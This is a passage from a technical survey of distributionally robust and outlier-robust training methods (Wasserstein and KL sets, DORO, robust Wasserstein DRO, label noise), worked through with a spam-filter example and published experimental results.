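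For linear filters, it is enough that the penalty $\rho\|w\|$ exceeds the gap between the true and the empirical hinge loss. If the features have norm at most $B$ and the weights have norm at most $M$, a standard argument from learning theory bounds the largest gap over all these filters by $2BM/\sqrt n$ on average over samples, whatever the dimension. For the ten-dimensional cube centred at zero, $B$ is about 1.58. With $M=5$ and 10,000 messages, the average gap is at most 0.16, and 95% confidence adds another 0.11. A radius of 0.053 is therefore enough for a filter of norm 5, which is less than a third of the smallest radius that could give coverage. This radius halves with four times as many messages.

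Jose Blanchet and several co-authors gave the first general rule of this kind. They looked for the smallest radius at which, with high probability, the set contains some distribution under which the best filter for the training distribution is also the best choice. At that filter, the slope of the expected loss is zero. The slope of the average loss on the sample differs from zero by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and moving the examples an average distance of the same order is typically enough to cancel the difference. The ideal filter is then among those that the set treats as plausible, but this does not give an upper bound on the loss of the filter that training returns.

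Kuhn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A bound on excess risk limits how much worse the trained filter is than the best one available, while a bound on out-of-sample disappointment limits how far the test loss can exceed the figure the developer computed in training. Coverage gives the second bound directly, but results with smaller radii may give either.

Blanchet's rule is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the sample grows while the dimension stays fixed. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) argues that developers need bounds for any sample size and dimension, especially when the data have many features and the sample is comparatively small. One such result, described in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, permits a radius of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ if the distribution has a density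 and the losses depend smoothly on the filter's parameters. With $d = 3{,}000$ features and $n = 10{,}000$ messages, this is about 0.028, apart from the constant. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) obtains finite-sample results for uncontaminated data without assuming transport inequalities, conditions on the distribution that relate Wasserstein distances to other measures of difference.

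A guarantee that does not rely on coverage depends on the filters. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) observe in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that such results typically need conditions on the complexity of the class of losses. A guarantee for linear filters does not apply to a neural network trained with the same radius.

Robustness also starts to matter statistically at a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$. According to an analysis by Blanchet and Shapiro, summarised by Kuhn and colleagues, DRO behaves like ERM in large samples if the radius shrinks faster than this, and the robustness penalty outweighs the sampling noise if it shrinks more slowly. At this rate, the penalty and the noise are of comparable size.

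### Guarantees for sets that reweight

An opponent who can only reweight the training messages gives them probability 1. A continuous distribution gives any finite list of messages probability 0, so the set excludes it at every finite radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a KL set centred on the sample contains a continuous training distribution with probability 0. Word counts are not continuous, but few long emails recur word for word, and a distribution falls outside the set if it gives positive probability to even one message absent from the training data.

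The worst-case mean can still exceed the true mean. For a small radius, it lies about $\sqrt{2\rho/\phi''(1)}\,s$ above the sample mean, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. By the central limit theorem, the true mean lies within about $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$ of the sample mean in 95% of samples, if the filter is fixed in advance. Setting the two margins equal, with $\phi''(1)=1$, gives $\rho=1.92/n$, so the radius shrinks like $1/n$ while the margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

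This is the idea behind empirical likelihood, a method that builds confidence intervals from reweighted samples. The constant 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% quantile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Kuhn and colleagues report a theorem by Lam that extends the interval from the risk of one fixed filter to the lowest risk any candidate can achieve, under regularity conditions and as $n$ grows.

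If 10,000 messages had the same mean loss of 0.53 and standard deviation of 0.868 as the earlier sample of ten, the radius would be 0.00019 and the worst-case mean 0.547. Protecting every group that makes up a fifth of the mail required a chi-square radius of 2, about ten thousand times as large. A radius chosen to cover sampling error therefore gives almost no protection against a change in the mixture of mail.

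Large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events fall, leads to a different set, which contains every $Q$ for which the KL divergence of the sample from $Q$ is at most a fixed $r$. With the divergence measured in this direction, $Q$ can put some probability on messages outside the sample. If only finitely many different messages are possible, the chance that the bound fails falls roughly like $e^{-rn}$, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that in large samples no other bound with this failure rate is less conservative. With $r=0.0003$, the chance is about 5% for 10,000 messages and $10^{-13}$ for 100,000. But because $r$ is fixed, the margin doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the worst-case risk never converges to the true risk. Letting the radius shrink more slowly than $1/n$, an approach called moderate deviations, restores convergence, but the failure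 probability then falls less steeply.

Such a set is useless for unbounded losses, whether it is fixed or shrinking. It allows the opponent to move a fraction $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to any message, so, as Chan and colleagues show, the worst-case risk is infinite even when the data are uncorrupted.

### Adding contamination to the radius

Chan and colleagues recall that if two distributions are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, one can be turned into the other by moving at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability. If no two points are more than $D$ apart, the average distance moved is at most $\varepsilon D$. By the triangle inequality, a Wasserstein ball that covers the training distribution will also cover the clean one if its radius is increased by $\varepsilon D$. The same increase is enough if an adversary replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample after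 seeing it.

With 100 features that each vary by at most 2, the Euclidean diameter is 20, so for $\varepsilon=0.05$ the extra radius is 1.0, however many examples there are. This adds a penalty of at least 1.0 to the hinge loss of a linear filter with weights of norm 1, so the resulting bound on its error rate is at least 1 and therefore uninformative. The set is far larger than the contamination requires, since it includes distributions in which every message has moved a distance of 1.0, although the contamination left 95% of them unchanged. If the filter classifies every message correctly with a margin of 1, a shift of that size can bring all of them to the decision boundary.

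Contamination affects the error rate itself much less, because a wrong verdict is an event and total variation limits the change in the probability of any event to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=0.05$, a filter with a 6% error rate on the training distribution has an error rate of at most 11% on the clean distribution. The Wasserstein allowance is useless because it converts a limit on how many messages are bad into a limit on how far messages have moved on average.

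Chan and colleagues study sets that keep the two kinds of error separate, with a KL radius for sampling and a total variation limit for contamination. They prove that these are the smallest sets with the required coverage. The opponent can still put a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the worst message, so the worst case is again infinite if the loss is unbounded. They attribute this to assuming nothing about the clean distribution. If it could be any distribution, a forged outlier can't be told apart from a genuine rare message, so methods designed to tolerate outliers need some assumption about the clean distribution.

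### A bulk set for unbounded losses

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) keeps Huber's contamination model but confines most of the opponent's power to a bounded region, the bulk, that holds nearly all of the data. The training data are clean, and contamination appears only at test time, when a fraction of the mail comes from an arbitrary source.

The method uses one part of the sample to choose the region's shape, for example an ellipsoid around the mean, and holds out the rest to set its size. The developer enlarges the region until the share of held-out messages inside it reaches $1-\gamma$ plus a margin for sampling error. With $m$ held-out messages the margin is $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, and the region then holds at least $1-\gamma$ of the training distribution with confidence $1-\delta$. Since $\gamma$ must be at least as large as the margin,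 certifying with 95% confidence that the region holds 95% of the mail takes at least 738 held-out messages. Chen and colleagues put the requirement at roughly a thousand and list it as a limitation of their method.

Inside the bulk the worst-case risk has a simple form,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{mean loss in the bulk}\;+\;\varepsilon\times\text{largest loss in the bulk}.$$

The largest loss also has a formula for a linear filter and an ellipsoid. Suppose ten features are normally distributed, the filter's score has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the mean hinge loss is 0.25. An ellipsoid holding 95% of the mail reaches 4.3 standard deviations from the centre, so the largest hinge loss is about 9.6. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the worst case is 0.72, which is finite but not tight. With 3,000 such features, the ellipsoid reaches 56 standard deviations, and $\varepsilon$ times the largest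 loss is already 5.6.

The full bound also includes a term for mail outside the bulk. If the loss has a finite second moment, this term is the root mean square loss on test data, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much mail falls outside the bulk. With $\gamma$ and the contamination both at 5%, the factor is 0.22 if all the contamination lands in the bulk and 0.31 if none does. The developer can use the training sample to certify the share of mail in the bulk, but does not know the contamination rate, where the contamination lands, or the root mean square test loss. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a decomposition of the risk when there are no test data.

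Contaminated training data would undermine that step as well. With 3,000 held-out messages and $\gamma=\delta=0.05$, the region must contain 97.5% of them. If slightly more than 2.5% are forgeries with extreme values, the region must expand to include some of them, which increases the largest loss in it.

Chen and colleagues combined their method with Group DRO and tested the combination on CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. They trained linear classifiers on fixed text features and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups defined by the label and the identities mentioned. The table gives mean percentages over 20 runs.

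| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO, bulk data only | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Bulk-calibrated Group DRO | 82.8 | 51.6 |

Restricting the training data to the bulk produced no gain by itself, so the improvement over Group DRO came from the added penalty on the largest loss. The experiment tests a change in the mixture of groups, with no contamination added to the test comments. Chen and colleagues also chose $\varepsilon$ for its performance on validation data, not from an estimate of contamination.

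### Choosing the radius by validation

Most developers train a classifier at each of several radii, test them all on examples kept out of training, and keep the best. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that cross-validation, which repeats this over different splits of the data, is a common way to set the radius. Cross-validation usually gives better classifiers than a radius taken from theory, because the theoretical radius has to work for the least favourable distribution that the assumptions allow, while validation tests the classifiers on the distribution at hand.

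The radius that performs best on the validation data may be far too small for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution, in which case the worst-case risk at that radius is not a guaranteed bound on the true risk. The validation data can provide a separate guarantee. With 20 candidate filters and 1,000 validation messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that no filter's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than 5.5 percentage points. This holds however the developer chose among the filters, but only for the distribution from which the validation messages came.

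That distribution is usually the training distribution, in which case validation gives the developer no reason to favour protection against a shift. Chen and colleagues note that one cannot tell from training data alone how contaminated the test data will be. The developer can instead hold out data that differ from the rest in a way that future data might. In an experiment on predicting Californian house prices, Chen and colleagues trained and tuned on the eastern half of the data, using whole geographical blocks for validation, and tested on the westernmost fifth. Their method's mean absolute error was 13% lower than that of the best competitor, a Wasserstein method. For the spam filter, the natural choice would be to validate on the most recent months.

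If the validation labels are also wrong, the effect depends on the kind of error. Under random label noise at rate $\eta$, a filter with error rate $p$ disagrees with the labels at a rate of $\eta+(1-2\eta)p$, which rises with $p$. The ranking of the filters therefore stays the same, although at $\eta=0.1$ the differences between them shrink by a fifth and take more data to detect.

Errors that depend on the message can reverse the ranking of the filters. In the newsletter example, filter A made 480 errors on 10,000 messages and filter B made 550. Replacing 36 messages that only B gets wrong with 36 that only A gets wrong makes B look better. Smaller groups are even easier to manipulate. In a group of 100 messages, five false labels can change the measured accuracy by five points, and a developer who selects for worst-group accuracy relies on such figures. When the same spammers have mislabelled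 both the training and the validation data, a filter that has learned their false labels scores higher in validation.

Checking a few validation labels by hand removes this bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 500 checked messages and 20 candidates, the 95% margin is 7.7 percentage points, eleven times the difference between filters A and B.

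## Outliers in the training data

Distributionally robust training by reweighting emphasises the examples with the highest losses, while methods from robust statistics usually discard them. The developer of an email classifier may expect next year's mail to change and also distrust part of this year's sample. They can't simply apply both rules, because a genuine message from an underrepresented group can have exactly the same loss as a forged one.

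### DRO with and without the worst-fitting examples

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested how much outliers matter in practice. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset to predict who would reoffend within two years, and measured its accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square DRO were both less accurate than ERM, overall and on the worst group, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training. Meanwhile, the worst-case risk fell steadily on both training and test data, so the researchers ruled out a failure of optimisation.

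They then removed outliers in five rounds. In each round they trained a new network by ERM and deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, which left 4,049 examples after the last round. Both DRO methods were accurate and stable when trained on this reduced set. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels (about 810) at random. ERM's accuracy fell slightly, while the accuracy of both DRO methods fell substantially and became unstable again.

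The deletion experiment is weaker evidence than the flipping experiment. It removed a fifth of the data, chosen for being hard to fit, and some of those examples were surely correct. DRO might have improved because there were few hard examples left to emphasise, whether or not they were errors. In the last experiment, the errors are known because the researchers introduced them. At that rate of label noise, CVaR over the worst fifth of the sample can put nearly all its weight on wrongly labelled examples.

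### Dropping the highest losses first

The method that Zhai and colleagues propose, also called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), removes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data before taking the worst case. Its objective is

$$\min_f\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(P')}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f;x,y)],\qquad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon H',$$

where $H'$ is whatever was removed and $\mathcal{U}(P')$ is a CVaR or chi-square set centred on the remaining data. The inner minimum is the favourable choice of robust statistics, and the maximum is the opponent of DRO. For a given filter, the best choice of $P'$ leaves out the examples with the highest losses.

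In each training step, the developer draws a batch of examples, computes their losses and discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, rounded down to a whole number of examples. The developer then finds the threshold $\eta$ that solves the dual problem for the rest of the batch and takes one gradient step. Discarded examples stay in the training set, so the developer can use them in a later step if their losses are no longer among the highest in the batch. If $\varepsilon$ is small, rounding down can mean that the developer discards nothing, as happens with $\varepsilon=0.005$ and a batch of fewer than 200 examples.

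In the ten-message example, CVaR at 20% was 1.9, and half the weight went to a mislabelled message with a loss of 3.0. Dropping that message lowers CVaR to 0.8 and puts all the weight on the two bank alerts.

Suppose instead that the tenth message is a genuine court summons, the only one in the data, and is correctly labelled "legitimate". The filter classifies it as spam, with the same loss of 3.0. DORO drops it as before, and CVaR again falls from 1.9 to 0.8. The summons contributes nothing to the next update, and the filter cannot learn from court summonses while their losses remain the highest. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, DORO also drops the bank alerts and CVaR falls to 0.1, although the filter is no better.

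This makes $\varepsilon$ difficult to choose. Zhai and colleagues' theory requires it to be at least the true fraction of outliers, but a value above the share of a rare group can remove the whole group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs they use in their main experiments, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. Some of those experiments dropped 1% of each batch, enough to remove every member of that group if their losses are the highest.

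### What the theory of DORO guarantees

The theorems apply when the training data follow Huber's contamination model and the loss is never negative. Suppose the trained filter's root mean square loss on clean data is at most $s$. If the filter exactly minimises the CVaR version of the DORO objective, its CVaR on the clean distribution exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times $s\sqrt\varepsilon$. The constant depends on the fraction $\alpha$ over which CVaR averages.

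Lighter tails in the loss distribution improve the rate. With a bounded fourth moment, the error is of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR but only $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square DRO. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ these factors are about 0.03 and 0.32, so the chi-square criterion is much harder to estimate from contaminated data. Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method with access only to the contaminated distribution can achieve a better rate in general.

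A separate theorem bounds the loss on the worst group in the clean data. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and the root mean square loss is at most $s$ for every candidate filter, the bound is the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3s}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

In the ten-message example, the DORO risk is 0.8, so the bound is at least 2.4. The actual mean loss on the bank alerts is 0.8, and a bound of 2.4 on the logistic loss implies nothing about the error rate. The theorem supports the method in principle, but it rarely gives a useful certificate.

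These results concern the exact minimum of the DORO risk, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge is hard to find for a neural network. Li and colleagues object that the batch algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and they construct a case where dropping the points with the highest losses keeps the adversary's points. The task is to estimate a mean, with squared distance as the loss and no reweighting. The clean points follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, so nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt d$ from the origin. The adversary puts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data at a single point, also $\sqrt d$ from the origin.

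In $d=400$ dimensions, with a fraction $\varepsilon=0.1$ of the data forged, the forged points are 20 units from the true mean and pull the sample average 2 units towards them. They are then 18 units from that average, while a typical clean point is 20.1 units away. Clean points therefore have the highest losses, and dropping them moves the estimate slightly further from the true mean, to about 2.2 units away. Further rounds don't correct this. In general, the error is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so it grows with the dimension.

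The example is consistent with DORO's theorem, although Li and colleagues conclude that the algorithm falls short of it. The theorem's bound depends on the size of the loss, and squared distances grow with the dimension. With 400 dimensions and their constant, the bound on the excess loss is about 500, while an estimate that is off by 2.2 has an excess loss of 5. The example does show that a guarantee stated in terms of the loss's moments can be very weak, and that the points with the highest losses may all be clean.

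### DORO on photographs and comments

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on two larger datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs, and BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic comments on CivilComments, which has 269,038 training comments. Each dataset had 16 overlapping groups. Training didn't use the group labels, but the researchers used them on validation data to pick the best model from each run. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the mean over ten runs on CelebA and five on CivilComments.

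| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO had a higher mean than the corresponding DRO method in all four comparisons, but the intervals are clearly separated only for CVaR on CelebA. Chi-square DRO's average accuracy on CelebA was 83.9% without DORO and 82.2% with it, although Zhai and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent for average accuracy too. The tuning also somewhat favours DORO. Zhai and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ for the best worst-group accuracy, and ordinary DRO is DORO with $\varepsilon=0$, so DORO had an extra setting to adjust.

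The gain in stability is clearer. On CelebA, DORO reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO. Worst-group accuracy still varied a lot, with standard deviations of 16.8 points for CVaR with DORO and 13.0 for chi-square DRO with DORO, compared with 8.6 for ERM. The choice of when to stop training therefore matters, and the researchers made it using group labels, which a developer may not have. They found no satisfactory way to choose a model without these labels and left this as an open question.

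On CelebA, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose as $\varepsilon$ increased, peaked at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and then fell. The researchers conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. That would explain the peak, but so would the loss of rare, correct examples at higher values of $\varepsilon$, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### A distance that ignores a few examples

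Outliers harm Wasserstein DRO differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 legitimate messages, someone replaced a message that had 3 links with one that had 10,003. The Wasserstein distance between the clean and corrupted samples is 10 links. A set centred on the corrupted sample must therefore have a radius of at least 10 to include the clean one, although 999 messages are unchanged.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, use a distance that disregards a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability:

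$$W^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\min_{P'}\ W(P',Q)\quad\text{over all } P' \text{ within total variation distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } P.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the distance between the two samples of 1,000 messages is zero. The ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{U}=\{Q\in\mathcal{G}:\ W^{\varepsilon}(P_{\text{train}},Q)\leq\rho\},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of distributions that the developer considers possible for clean data. A common choice limits the standard deviation to 1 in every direction. The radius $\rho$ covers small changes to many examples, along with sampling error when the centre is a sample.

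Without the class $\mathcal{G}$, the worst case would again be infinite for an unbounded loss. If the standard deviation is at most 1 in each of $d$ directions, the average squared distance from the mean is at most $d$. Any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability then has an average distance of at most $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ from the mean, so it contributes at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}=\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ to the overall average distance.

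This quantity reappears in the guarantee. Let $\hat f$ be the filter with the lowest worst-case risk and $f^*$ the best filter for the clean distribution. If the clean distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the clean risk of $\hat f$ is at most its worst-case risk, which in turn is at most the worst-case risk of $f^*$. Any two distributions in $\mathcal{U}$ are within an ordinary Wasserstein distance of order $\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. If the loss of $f^*$ rises by at most $K$ per unit of distance, its worst-case risk exceeds its clean risk by at most $K$ times that distance, so

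$$R_{P_0}(\hat f)-R_{P_0}(f^*)\ \lesssim\ K\left(\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Only the loss of $f^*$ needs a limited slope. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the contamination term is 2.2 for $K=1$, too large to be useful. If the clean data have tails as light as a normal distribution's, the term becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{d+\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or about 0.5. Nietert and colleagues prove that for bounded covariance no method can improve on the order $K(\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon})$ for every family of losses with slope at most $K$.

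If the loss of $f^*$ depends on only $k$ linear combinations of the data, the $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ in the bound improves to $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$. In linear regression, the loss depends only on the prediction and the recorded value, so $k$ is at most 2, and for $\varepsilon=0.05$ the term falls to 0.32. A linear filter's loss also depends only on the score and the label. But flipping the label of a message with a large score changes the hinge loss by a large amount, so the condition on the slope also requires bounded scores.

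To compute the worst case, Nietert and colleagues first estimate a centre $z_0$ for the clean data by averaging each feature after trimming its extreme values. They then replace $\mathcal{G}$ with a limit $\sigma^2$ on the average squared distance from $z_0$, and they restrict how the distance may ignore examples. Write $z$ for an example with its label and $\ell(z')$ for the loss at a new position $z'$. The worst-case risk is then

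$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\geq0}\ \lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho+\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\sup_{z'}\ \ell(z')-\lambda_1\|z'-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|z'-z\|\Big],$$

where CVaR averages over the worst fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training examples. As in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, $\lambda_2$ is the price of moving an example. The other price, $\lambda_1$, makes positions far from the centre expensive, which limits what a distant outlier can add. For a loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, such as the hinge loss of a linear filter, the whole problem is a finite convex programme.

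In a regression experiment with 10 dimensions and up to 100 examples, Nietert and colleagues multiplied the features of a tenth of the examples by 8 and their outcomes by $-64$. Their method had low excess risk when the assumed fraction of outliers was at least the true fraction. They designed the test so that ordinary Wasserstein DRO would do arbitrarily badly as the multiplier grew, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. They also show that matching their bounds efficiently requires the developer to know, up to constant factors, the size of the small changes and at least one of the outlier fraction $\varepsilon$ and the spread of the clean data.

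### Discarding probability at a price

The robust distance lets a fixed fraction of the probability disappear without penalty. Unbalanced optimal transport instead penalizes any probability created or destroyed. Moving a distant forgery then incurs a larger penalty than destroying it, while moving an ordinary message incurs a smaller one. The developer therefore sets the size of the penalty for creating or destroying probability instead of an exact fraction to remove.

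Li and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wang and co-authors that builds an ambiguity set from such a distance. It also subtracts from the loss a penalty based on prior knowledge, which reduces the weight of examples that look contaminated. In Wang and co-authors' experiments, the method withstood contaminated training data better than either ordinary Wasserstein DRO or the 2023 method. Li and colleagues point out that it has no explicit bound on the estimation error. The method relies largely on the penalty to separate forgeries from rare messages, so its success depends on how good the prior knowledge is.

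### Three objections to the robust Wasserstein set

Li and colleagues argue that the set of Nietert and colleagues suits outliers in the test data better than outliers in the training data. One complaint is that its error bound grows with the dimension. The matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable for general losses, but for linear models the $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$ term removes most of the problem in theory. However, the version that a computer can solve covers only forgeries added to the sample, not ones that replace clean examples. Its bound also includes the Wasserstein distance between the clean sample and the clean distribution, which hardly shrinks with more data when there are thousands of features.

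Another complaint is that the set can't handle robust mean estimation, the most basic task in the field, because the worst case is infinite with squared distance as the loss and the average limit ($p=1$), as it is for the exponential loss. But Li and colleagues state the 2023 problem without the class $\mathcal{G}$. They treat moment limits as an aid to computation, whereas Nietert and colleagues include $\mathcal{G}$ in the problem's definition and call such assumptions necessary. A limit on the covariance keeps the average squared distance finite. The 2023 theorems also exclude losses that grow faster than the $p$-th power of the distance, so they never covered squared loss with $p=1$.

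They do cover it with $p=2$, but the complaint is still partly valid in that case. If we assume only that the clean data have bounded covariance, the 2023 bound contains terms of order $\sqrt d$ and $d$ that remain even as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. According to Li and colleagues, specialised estimators can recover a mean to within order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\rho$ from data with both kinds of corruption, where $\sigma$ bounds the clean data's standard deviation.

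The remaining objection is that the computable version can still give an outlier more weight when its loss is high. Li and colleagues show that when $\rho$ is zero and $\sigma$ grows without limit, this version becomes CVaR over the worst fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training examples. In the ten-message example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this drops one of the seven messages that fit best. The mean loss of the other nine is 0.58, and the mislabelled message's weight rises from 10% to 11%. Dropping the message with the highest loss instead would give a mean loss of 0.26.

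Letting $\sigma$ grow without limit drops the assumption about clean data that the 2023 guarantee depends on, so this limiting case doesn't fairly describe the method in normal use. Nietert and colleagues had already pointed out the link to CVaR. With a finite $\sigma$, their bound on the clean risk holds even if the worst case gives outliers more weight, because the proof requires only that the set contains the clean distribution and that its members are close together. But limiting the spread does little about a mislabelled message with ordinary words, because that message isn't far from the centre. The objection is therefore stronger for wrong labels than for messages with extreme features.

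### Estimating the clean average inside training

Li and colleagues avoid the conflict by separating the two protections. They centre the Wasserstein set on the clean distribution, so for a linear filter with the hinge or logistic loss, the worst-case loss is the average clean loss plus the usual norm penalty, $\rho\|w\|_*$. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so contamination can't affect it. The remaining task is to minimise the average loss over clean messages when an adversary has inspected the sample and replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it.

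Robust statistics has good methods for estimating the mean of a list of vectors, but the loss is not a mean of vectors. The algorithm gets around this by writing each loss as a maximum of linear functions. For the hinge loss,

$$\max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)=\max_{0\leq\beta_i\leq1}\ \beta_i(1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i).$$

The best $\beta_i$ is 1 if the margin is below 1, and 0 if it is above. When all the $\beta_i$ are fixed, the objective is

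$$\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i\;-\;w\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i\Big)+\rho\|w\|_*,$$

so the features enter only through a weighted average of the messages. Training alternates between the filter's weights $w$, called the primal variables, and the multipliers $\beta_i$, called the dual variables. Each round has the following steps:

1. Extrapolate the multipliers a little in the direction of their last change.
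2. Estimate the weighted average of the messages with a method that tolerates outliers.
3. Update $w$ to reduce the objective, including the norm penalty, without moving too far from its previous value. This restraint weakens from round to round.
4. Update each $\beta_i$ from the new $w$ and the recorded message.

The final filter is a weighted average of the $w$ from all rounds. The number of rounds is of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

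Step 4 uses the raw data, including the forgeries. This is safe because each multiplier depends only on one message and on $w$. A forged message can corrupt only its own multiplier, so the list of weighted messages in the next round contains no more bad entries than before. Bounded multipliers also keep the clean entries well behaved. Li and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm, run on corrupted data, produces exactly the same filters as an idealised version that runs on well-behaved clean data and makes a small error in each average.

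The estimate in step 2 relies on variance. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$, those points must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the clean mean on average, which adds about $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2=\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. If the variance stays near its clean limit of $\sigma^2$, $\delta$ is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. The estimator finds the direction with the highest variance, lowers the weights of the points furthest out in that direction, and repeats until it has removed slightly more than a fixed share of the total weight.

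In the example with 400 dimensions, this succeeds where trimming by loss failed. The variance is about 37 in the direction of the forgeries and 0.9 in every other direction. Along that direction, the forgeries are 18 units from the sample average, while almost all clean points are within 6 units of it. The first pass removes all the forgeries. Later passes remove some clean points, but this changes the mean very little.

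For convex losses that change by at most $\zeta$ per unit of score, the trained filter's worst-case risk exceeds the minimum by at most order

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|_2\sqrt\varepsilon,$$

where $w^*$ is the optimal filter and $\sigma$ is now the largest standard deviation of the clean features in any direction. The bound holds with probability 0.99 in a large enough sample. It has no factor of $d$, although the required sample size grows at least like $d\log d/\varepsilon$. For 3,000 words and $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is about 1.2 million messages before constants. With $\sigma=\zeta=1$ and a filter of norm 5, the error is 0.7 times an unspecified constant, so the theorem is better evidence that the method scales to many features than a practical limit on errors.

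More data won't reduce the factor $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and no algorithm can improve it for all problems of this kind. For regression on data with bounded covariance, the lower bound of Nietert and colleagues with $k=1$ and $\rho=0$ has the same order. A false label on an ordinary message may survive the filtering in step 2 because it barely raises the variance. The guarantee still holds, since points that barely raise the variance can't shift the average far.

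The algorithm requires values for $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ and an upper estimate of the distance from the starting point to the optimal filter. Li and colleagues show how to refine a rough estimate of that distance by running the algorithm several times. Their main text contains no experiments, so it is unknown how the algorithm compares with DORO or the 2023 method on real data. The theorem covers future changes in features but not in the relation between features and labels. It also does not cover squared loss or the reweighting sets that DORO uses to protect unlabelled groups.

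Neural networks are also outside its scope. A network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, and its score isn't a linear function of the features, so the worst case doesn't reduce to a norm penalty and the data don't enter through a single weighted average of inputs. Of the methods in this section, only DORO applies to networks, and its algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can discard the rare examples it is supposed to protect.

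## Wrong labels

Outlier detection can miss a wrong label on an ordinary message. How the error rate varies from message to message mostly determines whether a developer can undo such errors without some correct labels.

### Which label noise can be undone without clean labels

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a message $x$ is really spam, and $\tilde p(x)$ the probability that users label it as spam. If they mislabel spam at the rate $\rho_+(x)$ and legitimate mail at the rate $\rho_-(x)$, then

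$$\tilde p(x)=\rho_-(x)+\big(1-\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)\big)\,p(x).$$

Under symmetric noise, both rates equal a constant $\eta$, and $\tilde p$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does. The filter with the lowest error rate on the noisy labels therefore also has the lowest error rate on the clean ones, as with the validation labels discussed earlier, and the developer doesn't need to know $\eta$ to find it. But when a linear filter is trained with a surrogate loss, a few false labels far from the boundary can still make it less accurate.

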